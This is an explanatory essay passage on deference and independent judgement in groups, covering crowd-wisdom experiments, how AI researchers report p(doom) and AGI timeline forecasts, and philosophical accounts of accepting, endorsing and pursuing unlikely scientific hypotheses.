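Voting one after another produced the opposite result from Becker's equal networks. Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) compared groups whose members answered independently with groups whose members could see earlier votes. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI, the laboratory groups had 10 to 14 members and answered 30 questions with two options each. On the 25 questions that most people answered correctly alone, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 in the independent groups, but 160 times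 out of 200 when people could see earlier votes. Individual votes were still more accurate on average when people could see earlier votes.

In an online version with 100 people per group, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on hard questions they could last to the end. As with the surgeons, an early majority can keep attracting votes without new evidence for it.

Frey and van de Rijt also included a few questions that most people got wrong, such as whether Napoleon's exile in 1814 was on Elba or Saint Helena. (It was Elba, but 57% of the independent answers were wrong.) Condorcet's theorem predicts that large independent groups will do very badly on such questions, and they did. The majority was right only 9% of the time in independent groups of 100, but 30% of the time when people could see earlier votes. The online groups of 15 showed no such improvement. When most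 people share a misconception, a few lucky or well-informed early voters can lead later voters to the right answer.

### Why the results differ

The timing of the first answers explains part of the difference. Becker's participants all answered alone before they saw anything, so everyone's information influenced what the others saw. On Estimize and in the sequential votes, people who answered early had more chance to influence the others. Da and Huang found that later forecasts on Estimize moved towards those of its most influential users, although those users were no more accurate than anyone else. Their early errors were therefore likely to remain in the final average.

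A group's accuracy also depends on how equally influence is spread among its members. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers this the main network property that determines accuracy. If one person has most of the influence, the average of a thousand people's answers may reflect little more than that person's opinion.

However, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) show in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that equal influence isn't always best. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those from Zurich and Becker's networks. When a few of the first guesses were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others.

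The Zurich students' estimates of Switzerland's population density show why. The correct answer was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of their first guesses was 2,644 because a few guesses were enormous. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess only 21% of the time. A randomly chosen person with a lot of influence is unlikely to be one of the few with an absurd answer, and will usually pull the group towards a more sensible one.

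But a group can fix this problem without a leader. The median of the same guesses was 130, which is much better than 2,644, and nobody had to defer to anyone else to get it. A group can collect everyone's answers privately and take the median before people compare them. It can also keep the first answers to use if the discussion goes badly.

### Asking each person for two numbers

A group can sometimes learn more by asking everyone a second question, such as what their estimate is after seeing each other's answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who change their estimates less. Becker's results suggest why this might work, since the people who changed their estimates least were often the most accurate. But the method also gives extra weight to people who don't change their estimates because they are stubborn.

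*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) instead proposes asking people what they think the answer is and what percentage of others will agree. The group then chooses the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted.

Suppose you ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. The capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect 80% of others to say yes. Those who know about Harrisburg also know that Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they expect 75% to say yes. On average, the group predicts about 78% yes and 22% no. In fact 35% say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method correctly picks it.

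This method can find the right answer when only a minority knows it, which no way of counting votes alone could do. In Prelec, Seung and McCoy's experiments, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But it relies on people predicting others' views reasonably well. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory, and the average prediction is that 6% do. The theory is then surprisingly popular, so the method will select it. It could select Ruth's view of the bridge for the same reason if the specialists underestimated how many engineers shared it.

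Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use a second question to correct an average. Suppose ten engineers estimate how many years a bridge will last. All ten have read the same survey, which suggests 20 years. Each has also made a separate inspection, and these inspections suggest 30 years on average. If the survey is about as informative as a single inspection, each engineer will sensibly give the two equal weight, so their average estimate is 25 years. But this gives the survey half of the total weight, as if it were ten separate surveys. Counting it once gives

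(20 + 10 × 30) / 11 ≈ 29 years

The people running the group may not know what the survey suggests or how much weight the engineers gave it. But they can ask each engineer to predict the average of the others' estimates. Each engineer knows that the others have read the survey, but has to guess what they saw at the bridge, and the best guess is the engineer's own estimate. On average, the engineers will predict 22.5 years. Their actual average is higher, at 25 years, because the inspections were more favourable than the survey. A cautious correction adds the difference of 2.5 years to the actual average once. The result, 27.5 years, is closer to the right answer.

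Neither method works properly if people have already adjusted their first answer to what others told them. The engineers' predictions show the survey's influence only because the organiser can assume that the rest of their estimates came from their own inspections.

### Voting for an answer and believing it

If groups benefit when people think for themselves, people may have a reason not to defer even in what they believe. Hazlett (2016), in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief*, uses a case much like Ash's to argue that non-deferential beliefs are valuable to society. Barnett takes Hazlett to be suggesting that the benefit to the team might give Ash a reason to believe p. Barnett disagrees, holding that Ash has a reason to vote for p but should still think that not-p is more likely.

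Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020) that experts should often make up their own minds instead of deferring to their colleagues. Most people can't assess the evidence on a technical question, so they rely on what the experts agree about. That agreement is worth much less if the experts have simply deferred to each other.

In an earlier paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), Dellsén argued that a few dissenters can make a consensus more convincing. Suppose a hundred experts each have an 80% chance of reaching the right answer independently. The chance that all of them get it right is about one in five billion. If all hundred agree anyway, either the question was easier than it seemed or they have been following each other. For the same reason, the one specialist's disagreement with the other eleven about Ruth's bridge is a small sign that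 the twelve were thinking for themselves.

Barnett has the stronger argument about Ash. If Violet is right 85% of the time, Ash knows that Violet is right in 65% of their disagreements. The team will score more points if Ash votes for p, but that doesn't change the percentage, so it isn't evidence for p. A prize for believing p wouldn't be evidence for it either. And the team gets the whole benefit from Ash's vote, whatever she believes.

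Dellsén's argument is harder to answer because the public seldom learns experts' independent impressions. Surveys usually record what experts believe. If those beliefs reflect deference to other experts, people who count them will make the mistake Charlie made about the oak tree. Barnett's solution is for experts to defer in their beliefs while keeping their independent impressions, but this helps the public only if surveys record those impressions and experts know how to report them. Until then, an expert who refuses to defer makes the consensus more informative, though their own beliefs will be somewhat less accurate.

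In *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, Skipper and Steglich-Petersen (2021) describe another way deferential beliefs can harm a group. Some groups want an answer even if it has a fair chance of being wrong, but they may get none if their members moderate their beliefs before the group decides. Suppose a panel of five adopts an answer when at least three members are 75% confident in it. Three members are 80% confident in p, and two are 80% confident in not-p. If the panel decides right away, it will adopt p. If the members first average their credences, all five will be 56% confident in p, and the panel will adopt neither answer.

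If the members' errors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right 80% of the time. The panel therefore had good reason to adopt p, but failed to do so because its members averaged their opinions. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen tentatively suggest that the group can count its members' first-order judgements instead of their moderated beliefs, which is close to Barnett's rule for the logic team. They don't conclude that people should stop moderating their beliefs.

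Ash may still end up believing p after the vote. Suppose Violet is right 85% of the time and the team votes three to two for p, with Violet on the losing side. Ash now knows that two of her other teammates got p and one got not-p. Before the vote, she thought p had a 35% chance of being correct, but now she should put it at 61%. She learned what her teammates got only because they voted for their own answers.

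## How people report their estimates of AI risk

Interviewers often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Most answer with a single number and don't say whether it is an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has distinguished between the two.

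In a 2024 video, Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. But he added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He thought 10 to 20% was plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Hinton does the opposite of what Aird advises, since the estimate he gives in public already takes other people's opinions into account. This suits an audience that will rely on Hinton alone. But if a journalist averages his 10 to 20% with his colleagues' estimates, the colleagues' opinions are counted twice.

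Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote only the first half of Hinton's statement, "more than 50 percent", in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is arguably the right half for a list of individual experts' opinions, but readers can't tell that Hinton's considered estimate is much lower, or which others on the list have adjusted their numbers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said about 20% in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said over 80% that year, up from about 20% in 2021. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. These numbers describe different events, so averaging them would make little sense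 even if they were all independent impressions.

Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike single numbers because they don't show why someone expects a catastrophe. Someone might have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. People who mistake the second belief for the first may give up on prevention.

Hinton's adjustment depends on knowing what other people think, and he got at least one person's view wrong. Earlier in the same video, he put Yudkowsky's confidence in the danger at 99.999%. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this and adds that so much confidence would be "insane".

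### Who defers to whom about timelines

People in AI safety also compare "timelines", their forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. If everyone's information came from the same ten or so people, but they treated each other's dates as independent, they would become far too confident. Clarke suggested that people say whom they are deferring to and how, or admit that they don't know whom to defer to.

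A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why they thought so, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying it. He asked a couple of those people, and they had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. Anyone who had believed the dozen people would also have been right, but would have been relying on one man's opinion.

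That month, Clarke also ran a survey in which users of the EA Forum and LessWrong could name the three people they deferred to most about AI timelines. It received 91 responses. Clarke and a colleague counted the names and grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. One cluster centred on Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its members' forecasts could look like several independent opinions while relying on much the same arguments.

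Respondents could also claim an "inside view" of their own. One of them later doubted having had one, and thought they had really had some confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the surrounding group. If others were equally eager to claim an inside view, the survey probably overstates how many people had an independent impression. It was also open to anyone who saw the announcement, and it didn't ask for reasons, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers in general form their timelines.

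A survey of deference can also miss people who react against an opinion because of who holds it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls this "anti-deference". He gives the example of the AI sceptic Gary Marcus saying that current systems can't lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people in the field may then expect AGI sooner than if he had said nothing.

Whom people defer to has changed since 2022. One of Clarke's model answers was that you defer to Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines in 2020. Cotra has since said that she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers like him. She thinks they understand the arguments as well as she does and have much more practical experience with the latest systems.

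In 2026 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He said he usually states probabilities closer to the view he would hold without deferring to others, to avoid deference cascades. He thinks deference makes little difference in his case, though he finds the two views hard to separate because he has formed his opinions by talking to so many people.

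When Greenblatt takes other people's forecasts into account, his median date for full automation moves later, but he also assigns a higher probability to it happening very soon. This can happen because a timeline spreads probability over many years, and other people's forecasts can add probability to both the early and late years. A median alone would leave out most of the information in such a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, told the podcaster Wiblin that his median for AI capable of transforming the world was 2038, but that he couldn't rule it out within nine months.

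Forecasters can find it hard to work out later why their estimates changed. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes a history of his estimates. In 2021, his median for AGI was 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. His median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He doesn't remember why he made the last change, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They may have changed his independent impression by giving him good arguments, or he may just have absorbed their conclusion.

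### When "all things considered" doesn't mean deference

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts from a mathematical model and an "all-things-considered" forecast by each author. Despite the name, these individual forecasts are mostly not all-things-considered beliefs in Aird's sense.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's settings, predicted that AI would fully automate coding in late 2030. Lifland adjusted this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because it ignored possible shortages of training data (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model and was glad he had. None of these reasons is another person's opinion, so his 2032 estimate is still largely an independent impression by Aird's definition.

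One of the model's inputs does contain deference. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses how much AI already speeds up programmers to estimate when it will automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought that programmers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. In the simplest version of the model, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it takes about 4¼ doublings to rise from 1 to 19.

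Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer. Using the longer figure moves the model's predicted date from about November 2027 to May 2028. A reader who took the model's output for Kokotajlo's independent impression would therefore attribute some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement to him, and would count that judgement twice if they averaged the three men's forecasts.

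The AI Futures Project gives surveys of experts much less weight. It argues that experts are nowhere near a consensus and that most don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI. At the end of 2025, the dates on forecasting sites were about 2030, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about 2027 and 2028. The project's members share a model and have discussed the evidence at length, but they don't fully defer to one another either. In August 2026, their medians for the automation of coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

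Because there are so many estimates, journalists have mixed them up. Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it. By the time it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of doom. His median had moved to the end of 2030, but the newspapers were comparing the year he had once thought most likely with a newer median, and some mistook the default forecast on the project's website for his when it used Lifland's settings.

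Since then their forecasts have moved the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that METR's report influenced them more than any other single source. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do without human AI researchers, a harder milestone than automating coding. So Lifland's adjustment a year earlier, from late 2030 to mid-2032, took him further from what he now believes.

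Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people revised their timelines after the same report. A listener who hears five forecasters announce earlier dates in the same week may be hearing about METR's estimate five times. Some of them may have studied METR's reasoning and found it convincing, while others simply trust METR, and the listener can't tell which from their new dates.

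### The weight one essayist gave to forecasters

In 2025, an essayist who had taken part in a public debate about AI doom calculated their p(doom). They listed eleven claims that would each, if true, be a reason not to expect doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a superintelligent AI would spare us. They estimated the probability of each claim and combined the estimates to get a p(doom) of 37.5%. This seemed much too high to them, so they discounted it for several reasons and ended up at 3.38%.

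The first reason was that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The second was that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, thought the risk was very low. The third was that AI developers and government officials, who presumably knew the most, didn't seem worried. Only the last two concern what other people believe about AI. The essayist could have already taken the failure of past prophecies into account in reaching the original estimate of 37.5%.

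A year later, the essayist's own estimate had risen slightly, to 42.2%, but the adjusted figure had jumped to 17.4%. The essayist had dropped the first reason because most prophets of doom knew little about the relevant science, whereas many of those warning about AI are leading experts in it. The essayist had also dropped the third, because insiders can overlook a risk or decide to run it anyway, and because they were no longer silent. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to help slow the pace of development.

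That left the superforecasters. Their median estimate in mid-2026 was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The essayist gave this a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

If the essayist had reduced the new estimate by the same proportion as the old one, the result would have been 3.8%. Almost all of the increase therefore came from the essayist changing their mind about whom to trust rather than about AI.

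The essayist admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80%, which the superforecasters had received the year before, would give 9% instead of 17%. The method of averaging matters even more. The essayist averaged the probabilities, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives very low estimates more influence and, with the same 60% weight, produces about 5%. So two people who agree on the risk, on the superforecasters' opinion and on how much to trust it could still report 17% and 5%.

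### Whose opinions to count

The result also depends on which group you defer to. Suppose your independent impression is a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and you give it a weight of ¼, as Ruth did with the bridge. The last column shows your all-things-considered estimate if you give the other ¾ to each of three groups in turn.

| Group | What they estimated | Their answer | Your new credence |
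| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% | 29% |
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 48% said at least 10%, so the median was below 10% | Below 17.5% |
| Superforecasters, May and June 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2.4% | 12% |

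The groups answered different questions. Only the first group's question clearly covers AI taking control of the world without killing anyone. One of the 59 put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. Others wouldn't call it disempowerment if the AIs in charge kept human values. So some of the difference between 25% and 2.4% comes from people predicting different things.

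The 59 respondents were guests at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk who had agreed to share their answers. People who think the risk is tiny seldom become leaders in preventing it, so the group was bound to give high estimates. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and complained that the organisers had circulated influential essays to them before the meeting. An organiser replied that many of the guests had probably answered before they read the essays. That may be true, but it doesn't resolve the problem with how the organisers chose the guests.

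Even this group's answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more, which pulled the mean up to 34%, well above the median. An earlier tournament for experts and superforecasters produced an even wider range. If you leave out seven people who put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, the 5th percentile of the answers was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Those differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so advice to defer to the experts is not very useful here.

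You could instead give most weight to whoever has been right about AI so far. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd suggests you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

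Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were better than most, but he had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

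This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to give them less weight on whether AI will kill people. If they expect powerful AI too late, they probably underestimate the danger in the next few decades. But the danger also depends on whether people can control powerful AI, and we can't tell that from benchmark scores or revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

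These results may also provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had predicted it would looked accurate on many questions at once. Company leaders might have said much the same even if progress had slowed, because they have products to sell and investors to impress.

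Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. If the risk is spread evenly, a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.4% a year, and a 2.4% chance is about 0.03% a year. A year without a catastrophe is almost certain under both forecasts, so it is very weak evidence about which group deserves the other ¾ of your credence.

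## Working on a view without believing it

In the early 1980s, most specialists thought that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, suspected a bacterium. Anyone who gave the specialists' opinion its proper weight would have thought that Marshall and Warren were probably wrong, but it would have been bad for medicine if they had stopped pursuing the idea for that reason. They were right, and in 2005 they shared a Nobel Prize.

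People who defer as much as they should will often conclude that their own best ideas are mistaken. Lewis thinks they can reasonably keep working on those ideas, because although each person will probably fail, there is a good chance that somebody will find a better approach if enough people try. A researcher who does this has to plan experiments around a hypothesis and defend it for years without believing it.

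### Accepting a claim

Ruth did something similar when she planned bus routes on the assumption that the bridge would stay open. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for reasoning or action in some setting, with or without believing it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, quotes L. Jonathan Cohen, who describes it as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so. Soter's example is a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while arguing his case, although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty.

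The lawyer can choose what to accept but not what to believe. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Firth, an atheist scientist could get a research grant only by coming to believe in God. The grant would lead to many discoveries, but that is no evidence that God exists, and most philosophers think the scientist couldn't form the belief just by deciding to. The lawyer can also stop accepting her client's innocence when she leaves the courtroom, but beliefs don't normally change with the context. Soter points out that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

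Because acceptance depends on practical aims, it can require more than belief as well as less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is steady but checks it before climbing because a fall would be bad. Until they check, they believe that it is steady but don't accept it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

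Bas van Fraassen used the idea to explain how scientists treat their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he held that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning right about everything observable. On this view, a physicist could spend a career on a theory of invisible particles without deciding whether the particles exist.

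These cases all differ somewhat from that of a researcher working on an unlikely hypothesis. The researcher expects that the hypothesis's predictions will probably fail, whereas van Fraassen's physicist expects the theory's predictions to come true. The researcher also adopts the hypothesis to find out whether it is true, whereas someone who accepts that a ladder is steady stops checking it.

### What makes a hypothesis worth pursuing

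In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it to see where it leads). He thought scientists should accept the theory that had solved the most problems, but could reasonably pursue one that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it had solved fewer overall. A new theory almost always starts behind an old one, so if scientists worked only on theories they already had reason to accept, they would rarely replace an old one.

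Pursuit-worthiness is how much a hypothesis merits work, which can differ greatly from how probable it is. For example, being easy to test is a good reason to work on a hypothesis but hardly any reason to believe it, since plenty of false claims are easy to test. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher calls this a "promise reason" and gives the example of John Dalton's theory of atoms. Chemists could picture atoms as lead shot or billiard balls, and these analogies suggested new lines of research even though atoms are not much like billiard balls.

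Other reasons to pursue a hypothesis depend on what everyone else is doing. If nobody is testing it, one person who starts may make a large difference. Fleisher notes that the lack of interest is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis, because other people may have had good grounds for leaving it alone.

### Fleisher's endorsement

In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher describes an entomologist, Ellie, who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous, and Ellie also thinks this is the likelier explanation. Few people are working on a newer hypothesis, that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. Ellie takes it up, collects evidence for it, defends it in print and sometimes says it is true. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

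Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. Typically, people who endorse a claim in a field of research are willing to assert it there, feel obliged to defend it, use it as a premise, plan their research around it and stay committed to it when evidence turns up against it. They must also think it might be true, and they endorse it to help the inquiry succeed. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics accepts the theory but doesn't endorse it in this sense, because physicists already know it isn't exactly true.

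If Ellie believed the signalling theory and then found that most experts rejected it, she might have to lower her credence below one half and stop believing it. She could still endorse it, because her endorsement never depended on the theory being probable. If she learns that eleven of her twelve closest colleagues reject it, she should become less confident in it, but she also learns that they are unlikely to test it if she doesn't.

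Fleisher thinks a field needs people with this kind of commitment, because evidence against a theory is sometimes misleading and somebody has to keep working on the theory long enough to find out. One example is the dispute over the small skeletons that archaeologists found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some researchers think the skeletons belonged to a separate human species, and others think they belonged to modern humans with a disease. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argue that this disagreement led each side to look for new evidence, re-examine old assumptions, and face objections from the other side that it might have ignored.

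It is hard to say which reasons for endorsing a theory are about inquiry and which are merely practical. Suppose the lab that studies one theory is next to a good sandwich shop, and Ellie thinks better when she isn't hungry. The sandwiches would improve her research, but they seem like the wrong kind of reason to endorse the theory. Fleisher replies that each field has its own standards for what counts as a reason, as chess does. A player may win more games by reaching across the board to show an intimidating tattoo, but that isn't a chess reason to do it. This reply is less convincing when Fleisher also counts a researcher's enthusiasm for a theory as a legitimate reason, because enthusiasm, like the sandwiches, helps only by making the researcher work better. Ellie can decide where to work without settling this, as long as she remembers that neither her enthusiasm nor the sandwiches are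 evidence for the theory.

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson calls endorsement "spineless" because it lets a speaker say at a conference that a theory is correct, then admit over drinks to being only 40% confident in it. She thinks people should hold their deepest convictions in every setting, such as the belief that factory farming is wrong. Fleisher agrees that people can be entitled to believe some controversial claims, including that one, but thinks it also took courage for Marshall and Warren to risk their careers on a theory that the evidence of the time didn't favour. If they could rationally defend only what they believed, they would have had to give up the theory or believe it more strongly than the evidence supported.

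### Barnett the one-boxer

In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett gives a different explanation of how philosophers can hold views they don't believe, using Newcomb's problem as an example. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box nearly always get the million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so you may as well take the extra thousand.

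Barnett has thought about Newcomb's problem many times, and one-boxing still seems right. But many of the decision theorists Barnett most respects are two-boxers, so Barnett's credence in one-boxing is probably below one half, and Barnett would probably bet on two-boxing if forced to choose. Barnett still counts as a one-boxer, because on this account a philosopher's view is their inclination, or independent impression.

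Most philosophers are compatibilists, who think that people could have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. That is some evidence for compatibilism, but no journal would publish a paper that defended the view by citing its popularity. This makes sense if the purpose of a paper is to change readers' inclinations, since a survey result can change only their all-things-considered beliefs.

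Ellie can endorse a theory without being inclined towards it. She chose the signalling theory because it was neglected, and it may never have seemed right to her. On Barnett's account, it would then not be her view, however well she defended it. Barnett could also be inclined towards one-boxing but not endorse it, because he thought enough people were already working on it. An inclination is therefore a better answer to "What do you think?" and endorsement a better answer to "What are you working on?" Fleisher combines the two by treating an inclination as one reason among others to pursue a theory. People work harder on ideas that seem right to them, and are quicker to spot new evidence for those ideas and objections to rival ones.

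### Ten entomologists

The argument for sending some people to work on unlikely theories can be made exact. Philip Kitcher began the modern discussion of it in 1990. Suppose that ten entomologists, including Ellie, want to know why the sunset moth is so colourful. They all agree that there is an 80% chance that the colours are a warning and a 20% chance that they are a signal. Each person who works on the correct theory has a ½ chance of finding proof, independently of the others, and nobody can prove the wrong one. If n of them work on the warning theory, the chance that somebody finds the answer is

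0.8 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + 0.2 × (1 − ½¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Working on warning | Working on signalling | Chance of finding the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 96.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

If all ten work on the warning theory, which is likelier, they have almost no chance of learning anything if it is false. The best division assigns four of them to the signalling theory, even though all ten think it is probably wrong. The first person on the signalling theory adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth person on the warning theory adds less than a tenth of a point.

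The four also have good reason to keep working on the signalling theory when evidence turns against it. Suppose new evidence lowers its probability from 20% to 5%. The best division then has three researchers on the theory and seven on its rival, so only one of the four should leave. Fleisher's formal account of endorsement adds a rule that a theory gains extra value for a researcher once they have endorsed it, so that they won't abandon it too easily. In this example, most of that persistence follows from the division of labour alone. The division of labour also gives a researcher a way to decide when to quit, a decision the extra rule makes harder.

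The result depends on the researchers being likely to duplicate each other's findings. If each had only a 5% chance of finding proof, a tenth person on the warning theory would still be very useful, so all ten should work on it. Nobody should take up the signalling theory until 28 people were working on the warning theory. A small field with a very hard problem may therefore do best to concentrate on its most promising idea.

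### What gets people to spread out

If everyone just wants to work on the true theory, they will all choose the warning theory, even when the best division is six and four. Kitcher and Michael Strevens therefore looked at rewards. Suppose the people working on whichever theory wins share the credit equally. If all ten work on the warning theory, each can expect 8% of the credit, while someone who switched to signalling could expect 10%. One person will switch. A second person could expect only 7.5% by switching, so the other nine will stay. The one switch raises the chance of finding the answer from 79.9% to 89.8%, even though nobody is trying to help the group.

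In 2003 Strevens showed that the group can do better if it rewards people for their marginal contribution, the amount by which they raise a project's chance of success. In this example, that leads to the best division, six and four. Kitcher and Strevens argued that science's convention of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first already works in this direction. It makes a crowded project less attractive to a latecomer.

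Fleisher objects that researchers shouldn't have to want fame to do what is best for their field. Ambition also gives people a reason to fake results. Someone who cares only about finding the truth can look at the table and see where they would contribute most. To do this, Ellie needs to know roughly how many other people are working on each theory.

### How long a field should stay divided

Kitcher takes the probabilities as given. But if they are wrong, people may discover this only by working on the theory they think is unlikely. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and reported no sign of bacteria living there. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers for almost thirty years, so nobody was likely to find out that Palmer had missed something.

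Kevin Zollman used this history to introduce a computer model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Simulated scientists choose between two treatments. Each uses whichever looks better so far and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment. Stubborn starting opinions had a similar benefit. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often stayed divided for too long.

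A simpler example shows why more information can do harm. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody yet knows that the new one is better. Three clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients. If each clinic looks only at its own results and gives up when fewer than half of its patients recover, there is a 0.5% chance that all three will give up. If they pool their results and apply the same rule to all thirty patients, that chance rises to 10%. The pooled figure is more accurate than any one clinic's, but if it wrongly suggests that the new treatment is worse, all three clinics stop using it and none collects the results that could reveal the mistake.

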